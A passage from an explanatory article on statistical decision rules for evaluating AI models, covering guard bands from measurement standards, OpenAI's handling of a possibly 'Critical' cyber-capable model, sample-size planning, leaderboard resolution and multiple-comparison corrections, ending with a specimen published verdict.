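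The burden of proof also determines whether a developer benefits from a small test. Suppose a model's true margin is −0.05 and a fifth of its answers change, as in the example. If a flag requires strong evidence, a test of 200 items flags the model about 36% of the time and a test of 50 items only about 12% of the time, so a developer who wants to avoid a flag benefits from testing less. If a pass requires strong evidence instead, a model with a true margin of +0.05 passes about 12% of the time with 50 items and 36% with 200, so its developer has a reason to run a larger test.

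### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has formal rules for this choice, because inspectors have to pass or fail parts, instruments and samples that they can't measure perfectly. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international organisation for legal metrology, distinguishes the *tolerance limit*, which applies to the true value, from the *acceptance limit*, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is a *guard band*.

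With no guard band, the two limits coincide. The guide calls this *simple acceptance* or "shared risk", because the producer and the customer both bear the consequences of wrong decisions. An item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. Inspectors usually accept this rule only when the measurement is precise. In one case from legal metrology, the uncertainty (about two standard errors) may be at most a third of the largest permitted error. An AI evaluator who cared about differences of 0.05 could apply the same condition before relying on the sign of the margin alone, but meeting it would require about 2,900 items at the evaluation example's rate of changed answers.

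*Guarded acceptance* sets the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, so that an item passes only if it is better than the tolerance limit by some margin. *Guarded rejection* sets the acceptance limit outside the tolerance limit, so that an item fails only if it is clearly beyond the tolerance limit. OIML illustrates guarded rejection with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard error is 2% of the measured speed. The radar has to show about 107 km/h for the probability that the driver is over the limit to be at least 99.9%. OIML justifies requiring such a high probability on the grounds that a ticket may lead to a court appearance.

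Another example is nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. The legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and one laboratory's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.20. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if it measures 2.37 or more, which gives 95% confidence that the true level is at or above the threshold. A lower standard of proof makes sense here because a suspect sample only goes on to a confirmation test.

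*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the association of bodies that accredit laboratories, lists common guard bands as multiples of U, which is about two standard errors. The table applies them to the 200-item example and adds the cost ratio each implies under a flat prior.

| Guard band | Largest risk of a wrong verdict | Implied cost of a missed flag, if a false flag costs 1 | Margin needed to pass | Verdict on 0.04 |
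|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 U | 0.16% for a pass | Over 600 | 0.094 | Flag |
| U | 2.5% for a pass | 39 | 0.063 | Flag |
| 0.83 U | 5% for a pass | 19 | 0.052 | Flag |
| None | 50% for either verdict | 1 | 0 | Pass |
| U, on the other side of the limit | 2.5% for a flag | 1/39 | −0.063 | Pass |

The standard of proof can change even within one industry. OIML's 2012 guide gives U as the default margin for checking machined parts under ISO 14253-1, while ILAC gives 0.83 U for the standard's 2017 edition. The smaller margin doubles the maximum risk of a wrong pass.

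The same measurement can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone measures. The customer specifies the rule and bears the risk of a wrong verdict. AI developers often test their own models under rules they wrote, while much of the risk falls on other people. ILAC's arrangement therefore doesn't suit this case unless someone outside the company has a say in the rule.

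### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI placed the burden of proof on safety in August 2026, when it was testing the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. As with other capability thresholds, a flag here means that the model has reached the dangerous level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things:

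- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do either, but it still tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The August measures were less than a complete halt, so they amounted to a default action for an undecided result.

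OpenAI then gathered more evidence, which it reported 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, the company also built a test from 20 more recent ones. Experts then set the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but in September OpenAI left the cut where it was, applying essentially the definition from April 2025.

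If OpenAI had waited for proof, work on a model with Critical abilities would have continued for more than three weeks under weaker controls. That supports acting early, though one case can't show how often such precautions are unnecessary. Precautions can also take computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is weak because it is true of any model that nobody has tested enough. OpenAI published it without a score, an interval or a probability, so outsiders could not tell whether it meant a 5% or a 60% chance. The statement would have been more informative if OpenAI had also described a result that would have ruled the level out.

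A developer that accepts the burden of proof alone may fall behind its rivals. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed in November that all developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. One reason it gave for common standards was the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training and testing in September.

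### The case against an undecided verdict

Evaluators can use an undecided verdict to avoid an unwelcome finding. With 50 items like those in the example, the interval extends about 0.12 on either side of the margin, so an evaluator could call almost any close comparison undecided and leave it there. Formal standards don't necessarily prevent this. *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, covers how to compare a measurement with a limit but explicitly excludes what to do when the result is inconclusive.

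An undecided verdict is best published with the action that applies until the next test and the number of items that test will use, both set in advance. Holding the model back in the meantime has the same immediate effect as a rule that passes models only on strong evidence, and releasing it has the same immediate effect as a rule that flags them only on strong evidence. The burden of proof therefore remains, but the undecided verdict stops readers from mistaking weak evidence of a problem for strong evidence.

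Laboratories already do something similar. Kiwa, a testing company, sorts results into four grades, accepts the better two and rejects the worse two, and marks the less certain acceptances with an asterisk. ILAC describes a version with four verdicts, including "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" on either side of the limit. The example would be a conditional pass, which is more informative than "undecided" because it shows which side of the limit the score is on. However, the verdict again changes abruptly at zero, since one answer can turn a conditional pass into a conditional fail.

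Some results will stay undecided however long testing continues, because the true margin is at or very near zero. The plan therefore needs a maximum number of items, after which the default action becomes final.

### How many items would settle it

If the margin stayed at 0.04 and the same share of answers changed, the interval would just clear zero with 477 items:

(1.96 × 0.445 / 0.04)² ≈ 477

However, if the true margin is 0.04, about half of all 477-item tests will give a smaller one, and their intervals will include zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero requires about 970 items, because the true margin must then be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The extra 0.84 standard errors allow for samples whose margin falls below the true one.

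The true margin may also be smaller than 0.04. At 0.02, the evaluator would need about 3,900 items for the same 80% chance. The example's data are compatible with a required sample of anything from about 150 items upward, and the true margin might even be zero, in which case no number of items would give that chance. Planning for the smallest difference that matters is safer than planning for the observed difference.

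Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns of a mistake that halves the calculated number of items needed to compare two models. In the paper's example, the models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.30. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires 1,028 items. Two common programs and a standard textbook formula give 736 for each model, assuming the models answer separate questions. Multiplying 736 by (1 − 0.30) to allow for the shared questions gives 515. This is too low because the calculation includes the variance of only one model's score, while the margin between the models depends on the variance of both.

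Checking the results as they arrive further increases the number of items needed. Kotawala used a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks, and at about 12,000 items it needed 2.15 times as many items as a single planned check.

### How well leaderboards separate models

Kotawala also measured how often public leaderboards have enough items to detect the differences they display. The measure is a ratio: the actual number of items divided by the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed between two models. A ratio below 1 means the gap is "unresolved". The 200-item example has a ratio of 200/973, or about 0.21.

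One leaderboard had five small open models and four benchmarks, which makes 40 comparisons.

| Gap in accuracy | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| Over 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Kotawala then took the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and compared each model with the one ranked just below it. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved. Questions in the same subject tend to favour the same model, and correcting for this raised the number of unresolved gaps to six. The 6.6-point gap between fourth and fifth place came mainly from particular subjects, so the correction raised the number of questions needed to detect it from 433 to 13,621.

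"Unresolved" covers more gaps than "undecided" does, because its cutoff is 2.80 standard errors rather than 1.96. For example, the gap between the models in eighth and ninth place has a p-value of about 0.007, so a 95% interval would exclude zero, but Kotawala counts the gap as unresolved. The interval rule would leave three of the nine MMLU-Pro comparisons undecided, while Kotawala counts four as unresolved. The ratio is more useful for planning the next test than for judging a completed one. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, it contains no information beyond the p-value.

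Even with thousands of questions, a verdict can depend on which statistical test the evaluator uses. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 everyday reasoning questions, Gemma 7B was right on 295 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, and the reverse happened on 249. One standard test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so an evaluator who had not named the test in advance could report either.

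### Flags across many models

A rule that rarely flags a single model by mistake is more likely to produce a false flag when it is applied to many. Suppose 25 models are all very slightly better than their references, and the evaluator flags a model only if its whole 95% interval is below zero. Each model has about a 2.5% chance of a false flag. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.975²⁵, or about 47%.

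The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error rate by the number of models. Each model then has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and the chance of at least one false flag among all the models is at most 2.5%. But a flag now requires a margin at least 3.09 standard errors below zero, so a model whose true margin is two standard errors below zero is flagged 14% of the time instead of 52%. Restoring an 80% chance of detecting a given shortfall takes about twice as many items. When Kotawala corrected for all 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard, the number of unresolved comparisons rose from 11 to 14.

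The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. With 25 models and a limit of 5%, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with thresholds of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. The evaluator then flags the model with the last p-value at or below its threshold, along with every model ranked before it.

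The correction must limit whichever error the burden of proof makes more serious. If models pass only on strong evidence, that error is a false pass. Correcting for false flags instead would make passing easier, which defeats the purpose of requiring strong evidence.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many models are truly worse than the reference. Suppose 90 of 100 models are very slightly better than the reference and the other ten are worse by two standard errors. Flagging every model whose measured margin is negative produces about 55 flags, 82% of them false. Requiring strong evidence reduces this to about seven flags, 30% of them false. The bootstrap probability printed beside each flag doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated from that model's items alone. An evaluator whose probabilities account for the other models can apply the cost rule to each model without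 further correction, provided the costs of separate mistakes add up.

A verdict can also be doubtful when the average error rate is low. ILAC notes that an instrument can pass a procedure whose average risk of false acceptance is 2% even though the risk for that instrument is close to 50%. A published entry should therefore give the probability that the verdict on that model is wrong, along with the number of models tested.

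### A specimen entry

The laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a pass or fail statement to identify the results it covers, the specification, and the decision rule, unless the specification already includes that rule. Kotawala's checklist for model comparisons adds the result for every item and the smallest margin the test could reliably detect. With 200 items, that margin is 2.80 × 0.0315, or about 0.088, so readers can see that the test was too small to reliably judge a margin of 0.04.

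The entry should describe the bootstrap probability as a share of resamples, not as the probability that the model is worse. The entry below combines these elements for the 200-item example, with invented dates.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Margin | +0.04 (24 answers gained, 16 lost, 160 unchanged) |
| 95% interval | −0.022 to 0.102 |
| Cut | Zero margin, fixed on 1 September 2026; test run on 14 September 2026 |
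| Decision rule | Pass if the whole interval is above zero, flag if it is wholly at or below zero, otherwise undecided |
| Verdict | Undecided; hold the release until the next test |
| Bootstrap probability | 0.12 of resamples at or below zero, calculated exactly, with ties included |
| Resampling unit | One item, with its two answers kept together |
| Number of items | 200; smallest margin with an 80% chance of detection, 0.088 |
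| Models tested | 1 |
| Next test | 970 new items, with one check at the end; if still undecided, the hold becomes final |
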